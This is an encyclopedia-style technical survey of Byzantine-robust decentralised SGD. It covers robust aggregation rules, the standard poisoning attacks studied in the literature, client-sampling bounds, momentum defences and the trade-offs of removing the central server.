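# Byzantine-robust decentralised SGD with randomly sampled peers

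## Training one model together when some participants send false updates

Byzantine-robust decentralised SGD is a family of methods for training one machine-learning model on many computers without a central server to coordinate them, when some of the computers may send false results. In the version with randomly sampled peers, each computer fetches models from a few others, chosen at random every round, and combines what it receives with a rule that limits the influence of outliers. SGD stands for stochastic gradient descent, the basis of most model training today. In distributed computing, a "Byzantine" participant is one that may do anything. The term comes from a 1982 paper by Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease about generals who must agree on a plan while some of them are traitors.

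The usual reason for training this way is that the data cannot leave their owners. Bourgerie, Girdzijauskas and Fodor (2026), in *From Euclidean to Graph-Structured Data*, a survey of the field, distinguish two common cases. In one, a few institutions such as hospitals or banks each hold a large private archive. In the other, up to millions of phones or similar devices each hold too little data to train a good model alone. Either way the participants exchange model parameters and keep the data at home. (That does not guarantee privacy, since an attacker can sometimes reconstruct training data from the updates, but privacy is a separate problem from false updates.)

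### SGD and the shared objective

A model is a long list of numbers, its parameters, which together form a vector $x$. Call each participating machine a node, and number the nodes from 1 to $n$. Node $i$ has data that follow some distribution $D_i$. For a single data point $\xi$, the loss $\ell(x,\xi)$ measures how badly the model with parameters $x$ does on that point, and the node's local loss is the average over its data:

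$$f_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim D_i}[\ell(x,\xi)].$$

The gradient $\nabla f_i(x)$ points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so a small step in the opposite direction lowers the loss. Computing it exactly requires a pass over all the node's data. SGD instead estimates it from a few randomly drawn data points and takes the step $x \leftarrow x - \eta g$, where $g$ is the estimate and the learning rate $\eta$ sets the step's length. Each estimate is noisy but correct on average, and much of the noise cancels over many small steps.

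If every node followed the rules, the natural target would be the average of all $n$ local losses. Once some nodes may lie, that target is useless, because nobody can check what data a liar has. The accepted target is the average over the honest nodes only, where $H$ is the set of nodes that follow the protocol:

$$F_H(x) = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{i \in H} f_i(x).$$

No node knows who belongs to $H$. The set exists in the analysis, as the standard against which researchers judge the result.

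Each round of training without a server has two phases, which *Robust Collaborative Learning with Linear Gradient Overhead* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) calls local and coordination. In the local phase, each node takes an SGD step on its own data. In the coordination phase, the nodes exchange the resulting models, and each node replaces its own with a combination of the models it now has. Without coordination, each node's model would be trained only on that node's data.

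### Three ways to exchange models

The most common arrangement uses a server. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2024) describes a round of the standard algorithm, federated averaging. The server sends its current model to a random subset of the nodes (its clients), each of them runs several SGD steps on local data and sends the result back, and the server averages the results. If all of 100 clients take part, a round takes 200 transfers, 100 down and 100 up; with a sample of 10 clients, it takes 20. Sampling keeps communication low, but all the clients depend on one machine, and anyone who controls it also controls the model.

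In all-to-all exchange, there is no server, and each node sends its model to every other node. With 100 nodes, that takes 100 × 99 = 9,900 transfers per round. A model with a billion parameters at two bytes each is 2 gigabytes, so a single round would move almost 20 terabytes. The number of transfers grows with the square of the number of nodes. With 1,000 nodes, each round takes 999,000 transfers, compared with 2,000 for a server that queries every node.

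In a fixed graph, each node exchanges models only with the same neighbours in every round. In the basic method, gossip averaging, node $i$ replaces its model with $\sum_j W_{ij}x_j$, a weighted average of its own model and its neighbours', with weights that add up to 1. If each of 100 nodes has four neighbours, a round takes 400 transfers. Sometimes a fixed graph is the only option, and *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning via ClippedGossip* (He, Karimireddy and Jaggi, 2022) gives the example of sensors that can reach only nearby sensors.

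The saving has two drawbacks. Information needs many rounds to cross a sparse graph, and a node with attackers for neighbours keeps them throughout training. He and colleagues point out that the overall share of attackers is a poor guide to the harm they can do. One attacker with heavily weighted links to every node can disturb the whole network, while many attackers with lightly weighted links may have little effect.

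### What a Byzantine node may do

Participants can send false updates unintentionally because of faulty hardware. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) studies defective chips that return wrong results without any error message, and cites Meta's count of six unplanned interruptions from this cause in 54 days of pre-training. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, found that such faults caused both short spikes in the loss and lasting divergence of the parameters. They propose detecting suspicious updates and recomputing the last step, which works for a company that runs its own cluster but not for separate owners with private data, who cannot recompute each other's steps.

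Theory uses one definition for bugs, bad data and sabotage. Up to $b$ of the $n$ nodes are Byzantine, meaning that they may send anything, including different models to different nodes in the same round. *Robust and Efficient Collaborative Learning* (El Mrini, Farhadkhani and Guerraoui, 2025) also assumes that a single omniscient adversary controls all the attackers and knows every honest node's update, the rule each node uses to combine models, and which peers each node has picked in the current round. In the version of He and colleagues, attackers cannot alter an honest node's memory or tamper with messages between honest nodes.

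Hardly any real attacker would know that much, but the assumption is useful because a guarantee against this adversary also holds against every weaker one, from a broken chip to a lone saboteur. The designer therefore doesn't have to guess which kind to defend against. Of two earlier defences, BRIDGE was originally tested against attackers that sent random vectors, and LEARN was tested with no attackers. Farhadkhani and colleagues later ran both against four stronger attacks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with 3 attackers among 16 nodes. Both stagnated at around 10% accuracy, which is what random guessing gives.

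A single attacker can make a plain average take any value. Suppose four honest nodes send 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1, which average to 1.0, and a fifth node wants the average of all five to be −50. The honest numbers add up to 4, so it sends 5 × (−50) − 4 = −254. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) proves the same for vectors and for every weighted sum with nonzero weights. The median of the five numbers, however, is still 1.0. Robust aggregation rules, the subject of the next section, build on this kind of resistance.

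### Why unusual data look like an attack

The number −254 stands out because the honest numbers agree so closely. In practice they often don't. Bourgerie and colleagues mention a hospital in a polluted area that records more respiratory disease than one in clean air, and hospitals that apply different standards when they diagnose high blood pressure. Models trained on such data pull in different directions with no dishonesty involved. The usual measure of this heterogeneity is a bound $G^2$ on the spread of the honest gradients, which must hold for every $x$:

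$$\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{i\in H}\|\nabla f_i(x)-\nabla F_H(x)\|^2 \le G^2.$$

This spread comes from differences between the nodes' data, such as those between a children's clinic and a geriatric ward, so larger samples don't remove it. Larger samples do reduce the noise in SGD, which makes even nodes with identical data send different gradients because each samples its own random data points.

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) point out in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* that a participant's "weird" update may be an attack, which the others should ignore, or may come from rare data, which the shared model lacks. The others cannot tell which from the update alone, so a rule that discards unusual updates will also discard honest data. The paper demonstrates this without any attackers on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, altered so that some digits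 were much rarer than others. When 20 machines held similar data, taking the median of each parameter separately gave 97.7% accuracy. When the data differed between machines, the median in effect dropped the rare digits and accuracy was 80.4%, while plain averaging stayed at 98.8%.

### The standard attacks

Researchers test defences against a small set of attacks, which the five numbers help to compare. The four honest values represent gradients, with an average of 1.0. In sign flipping, the attacker sends the gradient with its sign reversed, here −1.0. This attack is crude, and a hardware fault could produce the same value.

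The attack in Xie, Koyejo and Gupta's *Fall of Empires* (2019) is subtler. The attackers all send the same negative multiple of the honest average, often a small one. With the setting in *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021), they would send −0.1 times the honest average. They aim to make the inner product of the combined vector and the true gradient negative, so that the step increases the loss. This can happen even when the combined vector is guaranteed to lie close to the true gradient, because a vector can be close to a short gradient and still point the opposite way.

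In Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg's *A Little Is Enough* (2019), the attackers estimate the mean and standard deviation of the honest values for each parameter and send the mean minus a small multiple of the standard deviation. With a multiple of one, they would send about 0.93 here, which is closer to the average than the honest value of 0.9. A filter that removes the values furthest from the average would therefore remove an honest node before the attacker. The attack does harm because the same small push is repeated every round and adds up.

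The other two attacks exploit specific weaknesses. In the mimic attack, introduced by Karimireddy and colleagues, all the attackers copy one honest node's update. The update is genuine, but repeating it gives that node's data more weight and everyone else's less. With 5 attackers among 25 machines, the parameter-by-parameter median reached 90.8% accuracy on MNIST when the machines' data were alike and 64.3% when they differed. Dissensus, introduced by He and colleagues, is designed for graphs. Normally a node's honest neighbours pull its model towards theirs. The attacker sends each victim a different model, displaced in the opposite direction far enough that it can cancel or reverse this pull, and the honest models drift apart.

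### What counts as success

Finding the very best parameters is too much to ask. The loss of a neural network has many valleys, and the search for the lowest is computationally intractable in general, with or without attackers. So theorists ask for a point where the honest objective is nearly flat. El Mrini and colleagues call an algorithm $(b,\varepsilon)$-resilient if, despite $b$ Byzantine nodes, every honest node $i$ ends up with a model $\hat{x}_i$ such that

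$$\mathbb{E}\big[\|\nabla F_H(\hat{x}_i)\|^2\big] \le \varepsilon,$$

where the expectation runs over the algorithm's random choices. At a server there is one model to worry about. Here the condition applies to each honest node separately, so a good average of the honest models would not be enough if one of them were poor. Flatness is still a modest promise, since a mediocre valley is also flat, and that is one reason why papers in this field report test accuracy beside their theorems.

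The attackers must also be a minority. Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023) note in *Fixing by Mixing* that resilience is impossible in general for any $\varepsilon$ when at least half the nodes are Byzantine. Even a minority of attackers prevents $\varepsilon$ from being made arbitrarily small when the honest nodes' data differ.

A model with a single parameter shows why. Suppose up to 10 of 100 nodes may be attackers, and 90 nodes report the gradient $x$ while ten report $x - 10$. If the ten are attackers, the honest gradient is $x$ and the right answer is $x = 0$. If all 100 are honest and the ten have unusual data, the average gradient is $x - 1$ and the right answer is $x = 1$. The messages are the same in both cases, so an algorithm can't tell which is true. The best worst-case choice is $x = 0.5$, which leaves a squared gradient of 0.25 in either case, and more rounds of training can't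 reduce this error. In the second case $G^2$ is 9, and if the ten nodes' offset doubles to 20, both $G^2$ and the unavoidable error become four times as large.

Karimireddy and colleagues proved that for any algorithm there are cases in which the error is at least a constant times $(b/n)G^2$. This bound holds even with a trustworthy server, so a decentralised method whose error is of this order loses little by not having one.

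Karimireddy and colleagues also showed that the error can go to zero under a stronger assumption, as long as the attackers' share is small enough. The assumption is that the honest gradients grow more alike as the shared gradient shrinks, and all vanish at the same point. A model with enough parameters to fit every node's data at once has such a point, and they consider this typical of modern networks. The assumption fails where two hospitals label the same reading differently, because no model can fit both labels.

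In all-to-all exchange, each honest node receives every model, at most $b$ of the $n$ being false, but 100 nodes need 9,900 transfers a round. Fixed graphs need far fewer transfers only if they are sparse, and El Mrini and colleagues observe that the robust methods for them need a graph that stays connected even after losing nearly $2b$ nodes. With 10 attackers among 100 nodes, every node needs at least 20 neighbours, and if the attackers' share stays the same, that number grows in proportion to the network. In the 2025 algorithm RPEL, each node instead fetches models from a few randomly chosen peers and draws new ones every round. With 15 peers per node, 100 nodes would need 1,500 transfers a round, and no node would be stuck with bad neighbours. But a draw of 15 could include all 10 attackers, and hundreds of rounds give many chances for a bad draw, so it isn't obvious that a node can sample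 so few peers safely.

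## Robust averaging at a server that samples its clients, 2017 to 2024

The danger of a bad draw is easiest to study at a server, which draws one sample of clients per round and combines what they send. At first, though, researchers assumed that every client replied in every round, and looked for a better way to combine the replies. Suppose the server receives $m$ vectors and sets its combining rule to withstand $\hat b$ attackers among them, with $\hat b$ below $m/2$. If every client replies, $m$ equals $n$ and $\hat b$ can equal $b$.

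### Krum, the median and the trimmed mean

Suppose four honest clients send 0.8, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.3, an attacker sends 50, and the server is configured to tolerate one attacker. The honest values average 1.05, but the mean of all five values is 10.84.

Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues proposed in 2017, scores each vector by the sum of its squared distances to the nearest $m-\hat b$ vectors, counting the vector itself (the original version counted slightly fewer), and returns the vector with the lowest score. Here 1.0 and 1.1 tie at 0.14, 0.8 and 1.3 score 0.38, and 50 scores more than 7,000, so Krum returns 1.0 or 1.1. The server has to compute the distance between every pair of vectors, which for 100 clients means 4,950 distances, each across all the model's parameters. Because Krum returns a single client's vector, it does not average out the noise of SGD. Practitioners often prefer MultiKrum,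 which averages several of the lowest-scoring vectors.

Two rules that need less computation treat each parameter separately. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018) worked out their accuracy in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value, here 1.1. The coordinate-wise trimmed mean drops the $\hat b$ largest and the $\hat b$ smallest values and averages the rest, giving $(1.0+1.1+1.3)/3 \approx 1.13$. It drops the honest 0.8 along with the 50 because there is no way to know in advance whether the attacker's values will be high or low.

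When $m$ clients each hold $q$ data points from the same distribution and a share $a$ of the clients are attackers, the trimmed mean has an error of order $a/\sqrt{q} + 1/\sqrt{qm}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. No method can improve on that order. For a fixed $a$, adding clients shrinks only the second term, so reducing the first requires more data per client. The median's error has an extra term of order $1/q$, but the median needs weaker assumptions about the data.

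### One number for robustness

Early papers used different definitions of robustness, which made their results hard to compare. In *Fixing by Mixing*, Allouah and colleagues proposed a definition that covers the earlier ones. A rule $A$ has robustness coefficient $\kappa$ if, for any vectors $x_1,\dots,x_m$ and every set $S$ of $m-\hat b$ of them,

$$\|A(x_1,\dots,x_m)-\bar x_S\|^2 \;\le\; \kappa\cdot\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}\|x_i-\bar x_S\|^2,$$

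where $\bar x_S$ is the average over $S$. The inequality has to hold for every such set because the server doesn't know which one is honest. In the example, the trimmed mean misses the honest average by 0.083, so its squared error is 0.0069. The spread of the honest values is 0.0325, and the ratio of the two is 0.21. The best $\kappa$ for a rule is the largest ratio that any inputs can produce.

No rule can have a $\kappa$ below $\hat b/(m-2\hat b)$. For example, suppose $m=5$, $\hat b=1$, and the clients send 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1. If the four zeros are honest, their spread is zero, so the inequality requires the rule to return exactly 0. But the honest values could also be 0, 0, 0 and 1, with an average of 0.25 and a spread of 0.1875. The squared error is then 0.0625, which is one third of the spread, so $\kappa$ must be at least $1/3=\hat b/(m-2\hat b)$.

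This number feeds directly into the guarantee for training. Let $L$ bound how fast the gradient changes as the model moves. If all clients compute exact gradients and the server takes $T$ steps with learning rate $1/L$, Allouah and colleagues prove that the squared gradient of the honest objective at the final model is at most

$$4\kappa G^2 + \frac{4L\,(F_H(x_0)-F_H^*)}{T},$$

where $x_0$ is the starting model and $F_H^*$ the lowest possible loss. The second term vanishes with more rounds, while the first stays. Since every algorithm has an unavoidable error of order $(b/n)G^2$, the best a rule can do is to have a $\kappa$ that shrinks in proportion to the attackers' share.

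The trimmed mean has $\kappa = \frac{6\hat b}{m-2\hat b}\big(1+\frac{\hat b}{m-2\hat b}\big)$, which goes to zero as $\hat b/m$ does. For Krum and the median, $\kappa$ does not go to zero. Suppose half of 1,000 honest clients send −1, the other half send +1, and one attacker sends +1. The median and Krum both return +1, although the honest average is 0, so a single attacker among 1,001 clients causes a squared error as large as the variance of the honest values.

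Most known values of $\kappa$ are upper bounds, and some are loose. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, lowered the factor in Krum's bound from 6 to about 5.8 and gave the first bounds on $\kappa$ for MultiKrum. With five inputs and one attacker, their results put Krum's best $\kappa$ between 1 and 7.8. For the version of MultiKrum that averages four of the five inputs, the range is 1.3 to 4.4.

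### Nearest-neighbour mixing

The server performs nearest-neighbour mixing (NNM) before it applies one of these rules. NNM replaces every vector with the average of its $m-\hat b$ nearest vectors, again counting the vector itself. In the example, each of the four honest values has the other three as its nearest neighbours, so all four become 1.05. The attacker's 50 becomes the average of 50, 1.3, 1.1 and 1.0, which is 13.35. Trimming then removes the 13.35 and one of the four copies of 1.05, and the remaining values average 1.05, which is the honest average.

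The result is this clean only because the attacker's value, 50, is so far from the honest ones. If the attacker sends 1.35 instead, mixing averages the honest values 1.1 and 1.3 with it rather than with 0.8. The five mixed values are then 1.05, 1.05 and three copies of 1.1875, and their trimmed mean is 1.14. Trimming without mixing gives 1.13, and the plain mean, 1.11, is closer to the truth than either. Robust rules limit the worst an attacker can do, but they don't remove the effect of a small, well-chosen deviation.

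Allouah and colleagues prove that NNM followed by a rule with coefficient $\kappa$ has a coefficient of at most

$$\kappa' \le \frac{8\hat b}{m-\hat b}\,(\kappa+1).$$

So even Krum and the median get a coefficient that shrinks as the attackers' share of clients falls. With 10 attackers among 1,000 clients, the bound for Krum falls from 6.1 to 0.57. But because of the factor of 8, the formula improves the bounds for Krum and the median only when attackers make up less than about a tenth of the clients.

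In experiments, NNM helped well beyond that range. Allouah and colleagues trained a network on MNIST with 17 clients, 4 of them attackers, and gave the clients very different mixes of digits. They ran five attacks against each rule. The table shows each rule's lowest accuracy across the attacks, next to the bound on $\kappa$ that their formulas give for 4 attackers among 17 clients. The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the vectors.

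| Rule | Bound on κ, alone | Bound on κ, with NNM | Lowest accuracy, alone | Lowest accuracy, with NNM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 8.7 | 23.8 | 10.2% | 70.1% |
| Median | 8.3 | 23.0 | 19.5% | 75.2% |
| Geometric median | 8.3 | 23.0 | 57.9% | 75.3% |
| Trimmed mean | 3.9 | 11.9 | 27.5% | 79.0% |

NNM worsens every bound but greatly improves every accuracy. This is possible because an upper bound can be far from the true value, but it means that $\kappa$ doesn't explain why NNM works so well here. Allouah and colleagues suspect that an average-case rather than worst-case analysis would explain it for the trimmed mean. NNM can also reduce accuracy. Against *A Little Is Enough*, the geometric median reached 92.0% alone and 81.3% with NNM. 79% is also still well below the 98.0% that plain averaging reached without attackers.

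The same experiments included bucketing, an older remedy in which the server randomly divides the vectors into small groups and passes on each group's average. Its lowest accuracies were between 36% and 43%. Bucketing reduces the spread among honest vectors on average, but an unlucky grouping can let the attackers influence many groups.

### Momentum against attacks that build up

Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) proved in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* that a good aggregation rule for a single round is not enough. Their result covers every method that does not track which client sent which vector in earlier rounds, including Krum, the median and the trimmed mean. Even if all clients have the same data distribution and the loss is strongly convex, attackers can keep such a method away from the optimum indefinitely by repeating a small bias hidden in the noise of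 the honest gradients. The remaining error is at least of the order of the attackers' share times $\sigma^2$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of an honest client's stochastic gradient.

The remedy is local momentum. Instead of its latest gradient $g_t$, each client sends a running average of its gradients,

$$m_t = (1-\beta)\,g_t + \beta\, m_{t-1},$$

with $\beta$ typically 0.9 or more. Over many rounds the honest noise largely cancels. If the noise is independent from round to round, $\beta = 0.9$ cuts its variance to about a nineteenth and its standard deviation to less than a quarter. A push that repeats every round doesn't cancel, so an attacker who wants to stay hidden must make it about four times smaller. With identical data, Karimireddy and colleagues show that the error then goes to zero as training continues. When the clients' data differ, Allouah and colleagues obtain a remaining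 error of at most $36\kappa G^2$, with no contribution from $\sigma^2$.

Momentum helps only if the attackers stay the same. Karimireddy and colleagues point out that if a different group of clients could turn Byzantine each round, their impossibility result would also apply to methods with memory. They suggest that participants register in advance, so that an attacker cannot return under a new name.

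Combining local momentum with a robust aggregation rule soon became standard. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022) analyses the combination for a class of rules. *Byzantine-Robust Muon* (2026) adapts the approach to a newer optimiser, and its server still aggregates the clients' momentum vectors.

### FedRo and the size of the sample

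All these guarantees assume that attackers send a minority of the vectors the server receives. Having a minority of attackers in the population ensures this when every client replies, but not when the server samples clients. Suppose 30 of 150 clients are attackers and the server draws 10 clients per round. In 2.8% of rounds, at least five of the ten are attackers, which is more than any rule can withstand. This happens about 14 times in 500 rounds, and one such round is enough for the attackers to move the model anywhere. With one client per round, failure is almost certain. Even if only a tenth of the clients are attackers, the chance of drawing an honest client in all 500 rounds is $0.9^{500}$, or about $10^{-23}$.

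In *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2024), Allouah and colleagues asked how large the sample must be. They studied FedRo, a version of federated averaging that replaces the average with a robust rule. In each round the server samples $m$ clients, and each honest one takes $K$ SGD steps. An earlier analysis had assumed that attackers made up less than a third of every sample. FedRo's guarantee instead assumes that $b$ of the $n$ clients are attackers, and bounds the probability of drawing a sample with too many of them.

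The central quantity is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two proportions,

$$D(\alpha,\beta)=\alpha\ln\frac{\alpha}{\beta}+(1-\alpha)\ln\frac{1-\alpha}{1-\beta},$$

which measures how surprising it is to see a share $\alpha$ in a sample when the true share is $\beta$. The chance that attackers make up at least a share $\alpha$ of $m$ random clients is at most $e^{-mD(\alpha,\,b/n)}$, so it falls exponentially with the sample size. There are $T$ rounds in which something can go wrong, and adding up their risks gives the condition. With probability at least $p$, no sample in any round has more than $\hat b$ attackers if $\hat b/m$ lies between $b/n$ and 1/2 and

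$$m \;\ge\; \min\left\{n,\; \frac{\ln\big(T/(1-p)\big)}{D(\hat b/m,\; b/n)}\right\}.$$

The unknown $m$ appears on both sides, so Allouah and colleagues also give a threshold above which a suitable $\hat b$ always exists:

$$m_{\text{th}} = \left\lceil \frac{\ln\big(4T/(1-p)\big)}{D(1/2,\; b/n)}\right\rceil + 2.$$

For $n=150$, $b=15$, 500 rounds and $p=0.99$, the logarithm is 12.2 and the divergence is 0.511, which gives $m=26$. Allouah and colleagues pair this $m$ with $\hat b=11$. With 11/26 in the condition, $mD$ is 9.2, short of the required 10.8. But sampling more than 11 attackers means sampling at least 12, and with 12/26 $mD$ is 11.2, which meets the requirement. Training for 1,500 rounds requires 29 clients per round, so tripling the length of training adds only three clients per round.

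They call the threshold tight because, if $m$ is smaller by more than a constant factor, sampling must fail with more than the permitted probability. But the factor is large. In the example, their impossibility result rules out only samples of one or two clients, while the sufficient condition requires 26. An exact count of the possible samples shows that 15 clients are enough. The chance that eight or more of them are attackers in at least one of the 500 rounds is 0.3%. With 13 clients, the chance of seven or more is 1.4%, which is slightly too high.

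In an experiment with more attackers, the smallest workable sample was also below the formula's threshold. Allouah and colleagues trained a small network on FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters, with 30 attackers among 150 clients. They used NNM with the trimmed mean and set $\hat b$ to half the sample. Training failed when the server sampled fewer than about 30 clients. The formula for $m_{\text{th}}$ gives 57, so a designer who followed it would use almost twice the communication that this experiment needed.

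### Diminishing returns from larger samples

A sample size just above the threshold keeps the attackers from taking over, but it gives only a weak guarantee on the final model. With 26 clients and $\hat b=11$, the lower bound $\hat b/(m-2\hat b)$ on $\kappa$ is 2.75. If all 150 clients reply and 15 of them are attackers, it is 0.125. By this measure, sampling makes the unavoidable part of the error 22 times larger, because the rule must tolerate samples with a much higher fraction of attackers than the population.

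Larger samples resemble the population more closely, so $\hat b/m$ can move down towards $b/n$. Allouah and colleagues show that it comes within a constant factor once

$$m \ge 2+\left\lceil u\,\ln\frac{4T}{1-p}\right\rceil,$$

where $u$ is the larger of $3/a$ and $4/(1-2a)^2$, and $a=b/n$ is the attackers' share of all clients. They call what happens beyond this point a diminishing return. More clients can still improve the constants, but the order of the error that attackers cause stays the same. In ordinary federated averaging, by contrast, larger samples usually keep reducing the leading error term.

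For 1,000 clients, a fifth of them attackers, and 500 rounds, the formula gives a sample of 186 clients. The rule must then withstand 65 attackers in the sample, or 35%, although only 20% of all clients are attackers. The population size doesn't appear in the formula, so 186 clients would also be enough out of a million. In a small population, sampling may not reduce the number of clients needed. With $n=150$ and $b=15$, the formula gives 369, which is more than the number of clients, so the guarantee of this order holds only if all 150 reply.

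These calculations concern one server that draws one sample of clients per round. Without a server, every honest node draws its own sample, and every sample must contain few enough Byzantine nodes for robust averaging to work.

### Clients that take part only now and then

Another weakness of FedRo's guarantee is that an error of order $\kappa(\sigma^2/K + G^2)$ remains however many rounds are run. Local momentum would remove the $\sigma^2$ part, which comes from noise that attackers can hide in. FedRo doesn't use momentum, because a running average over ten gradients requires a client to take part about ten times. If a server samples 100 of a million phones in each of 500 rounds, it makes 50,000 selections, so at least 95% of the phones never take part. Even if a phone is sampled twice, the model may have changed completely since the phone computed its older gradient.

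FedRo instead divides the noise term by $K$, the number of local steps, because a client that takes many small steps before it replies averages the noise of many gradients within a single round. Additional local steps don't reduce the $G^2$ term. In experiments with 5 to 35 local steps, more steps improved accuracy against the stronger attacks.

*Delayed Momentum Aggregation* (Otsuka, Takezawa and Yamada, 2025) moves the memory to the server, which keeps the last momentum vector of every client. In each round the server updates the vectors of the sampled clients, scales the others down slightly, and applies the robust rule to all $n$ vectors. The attackers' share of these vectors is always $b/n$, even when every sampled client is an attacker.

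Otsuka and colleagues trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with 25 clients, a fifth of them attackers, and a participation rate of 10%. Methods that aggregated only the current sample of clients collapsed in the first pass through the data, while theirs kept learning. Their proof covers much milder conditions. The example they give of its condition, for a typical aggregation rule and the same participation rate, allows an attacker share of about 0.2%. The server also has to store one vector per client, which would take 2,000 terabytes for a 2-gigabyte model and a million phones.

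### Surviving rounds with an attacker majority

*Byzantine Robustness and Partial Participation Can Be Achieved at Once* (Malinovsky, Richtárik and colleagues, 2023) accepts that attackers will sometimes dominate a sample and limits the damage they can do when that happens. The server keeps a running estimate $g$ of the gradient. In most rounds, each sampled client computes the gradient at the new and previous models on the same data points and sends only the difference. If the model has moved a distance $d$, an honest difference is at most $Ld$ long. The server therefore shortens (clips) any difference longer than $2Ld$ to that length, then adds the robust aggregate of the clipped differences to $g$.

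Suppose $L$ is 10 and the model has moved by 0.01. Honest differences are at most 0.1 long, and the server cuts an attacker's difference of 50 down to 0.2. Even a sample entirely of attackers can then shift $g$ only slightly, and by less as the model settles. The method provably converges with a single sampled client per round. To keep small errors from accumulating, the server, with a small probability $r$, samples more clients, has them compute gradients over all their data, and restarts $g$.

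Malinovsky and colleagues tested their method with and without clipping against an attack they call shift-back. The attackers behave honestly until they hold a majority in a sample, and then they push the model back towards its starting point. With 5 attackers among 20 clients and 4 clients sampled per round, they hold a majority in about 3% of rounds. Without clipping, the method stayed stuck at the start even though all clients had the same data, while with clipping it converged to the exact solution.

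When clients' data differ, the error bound of Malinovsky and colleagues has a remaining term of the order of the attackers' share times $G^2/r$. Allouah and colleagues object that this is worse than optimal by a factor of $1/r$. To keep the amount of computation close to that of SGD, $r$ has to be about one divided by the number of data points per client, so with 1,000 points each the bound would be 1,000 times larger than optimal. They also object that the analysis requires all clients to take part in the occasional large rounds.

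The objection about full participation doesn't apply to the published theorem, which requires only that a large round include enough clients to keep the attackers within the rule's limit even if all of them are sampled. With 150 clients, 15 attackers and a rule that withstands 40%, a large round needs 38 clients. The objection about $1/r$ is valid, though clients that use larger batches can use a larger $r$. With batches of 50 out of 1,000 points, $r$ can be about 0.05, which makes the factor 20. Malinovsky and colleagues note that their remaining error matches that of the earlier full-participation method they built on, so the factor doesn't come from sampling clients. This remaining error is also an upper bound, and the actual error may be smaller. When all clients have the same data, $G$ is zero and the term disappears.

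The dispute matters less for neural networks than it seems, because the method with the proof relies on a kind of noise reduction that works poorly in deep learning. For their neural network experiments, Malinovsky and colleagues switched to a version with momentum, for which they have no proof. In tests by Otsuka and colleagues, that version withstood attacker majorities but reached lower accuracy than storing every client's momentum. It also came last when there were no attackers, which they attribute to clipping distorting honest vectors.

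## Removing the server: all-to-all exchange and random committees, 2021 to 2026

A server that collects every update is a single point of failure. *GISKARD* (Touat, Sabater and colleagues, 2026) also raises a governance objection, which is that whoever runs the server chooses the training objective, the model's architecture and the aggregation rule. Ten hospitals might agree to train a model together but disagree on who should make those choices.

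Removing the server gives attackers new options, so it is doubtful that decentralised training resists them better, as some of its advocates say. Much of the work on all-to-all exchange has gone into blocking those options.

### Drift and inconsistent messages

With a server, an attacker sends one vector per round, and all clients get the same model back. Without a server, each honest node has its own model and must defend it using only the messages it receives, and an attacker can send a different message to each node.

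Suppose five nodes train a model with one parameter. Two honest nodes have the value 0, two have 1, and the fifth is an attacker. All five exchange values, and each honest node takes the median. The attacker sends 0 to the nodes at 0 and 1 to the nodes at 1. A node at 0 takes the median of 0, 0, 0, 1, 1 and stays at 0, while a node at 1 takes the median of 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 and stays at 1. The attacker can repeat this forever. With a server, the attacker could send only one value, and all four honest nodes would end the round with the same model.

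This drift matters because each node computes its gradient at its own model. The further apart the models are, the less useful one node's gradient is for improving the other nodes' models. Averaging the models at the end doesn't reliably help, since the average of two good neural networks can perform badly.

Drift can arise even when attackers send every node the same message. If messages can be late, a node cannot wait for all of them, because an attacker might never reply. Nodes then combine different subsets of the models and get different results.

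### The argument that a server is at least as robust

Raynal, Pasquini and Troncoso (2023), in *Can Decentralized Learning be more robust than Federated Learning?*, argue that it cannot. Part of their argument is that an attacker has more influence on its neighbours than it would have on a server's model. If a server limits the size of each contribution, one client among $n$ has a $1/n$ influence on the shared model. A node with $k$ neighbours receives only $k$ models, so each neighbour's influence on it is about $1/k$. In a network of 1,000 nodes with ten neighbours each, an attacker's influence on each neighbour is about 100 times what it would be on a server's model. All-to-all exchange reduces this influence to $1/n$ but raises traffic from order $n$ to order $n^2$.

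Attackers also learn more without a server, because a node receives each neighbour's individual model, whereas a client normally receives only the server's combined model. An attacker can use the individual models to calculate, for each victim, the vector that cancels all the honest contributions and replaces them with a model the attacker has chosen. Raynal and colleagues call this the state-override attack. In their sandtrap attack, the attacker cancels the honest contributions for only one victim, leaving that victim to train on its own data.

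They tested both attacks on MNIST with eight honest nodes and one attacker, dividing the digits unevenly among the nodes. Each node had four neighbours in a grid and used clipping as a defence, shortening the difference between a received model and its own to a fixed maximum length. Accuracy was 87.0% without an attack. State override reduced it to 9.8%, about the same as guessing, because the attacker chose a model of all zeros. Under the sandtrap attack, the victim ended at 9.2% and the other nodes averaged 49.4%. Clipping delayed the takeover but did not prevent it, because it limited only how far the attacker could move a model in one round.

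To isolate the effect of inconsistent messages, Raynal and colleagues then connected all nine nodes to each other and used plain averaging. The attacker sent each node a slightly noisy copy of that node's own model. In the version with a server, it sent a noisy copy of the honest average. Accuracy was lower without the server, and a short calculation suggests why. From the same starting models, both attacks produce the same average of the honest models. But without a server, each node gets its own model back and counts it almost twice, so about a tenth of its deviation from the others survives the exchange, while a server removes all of it.

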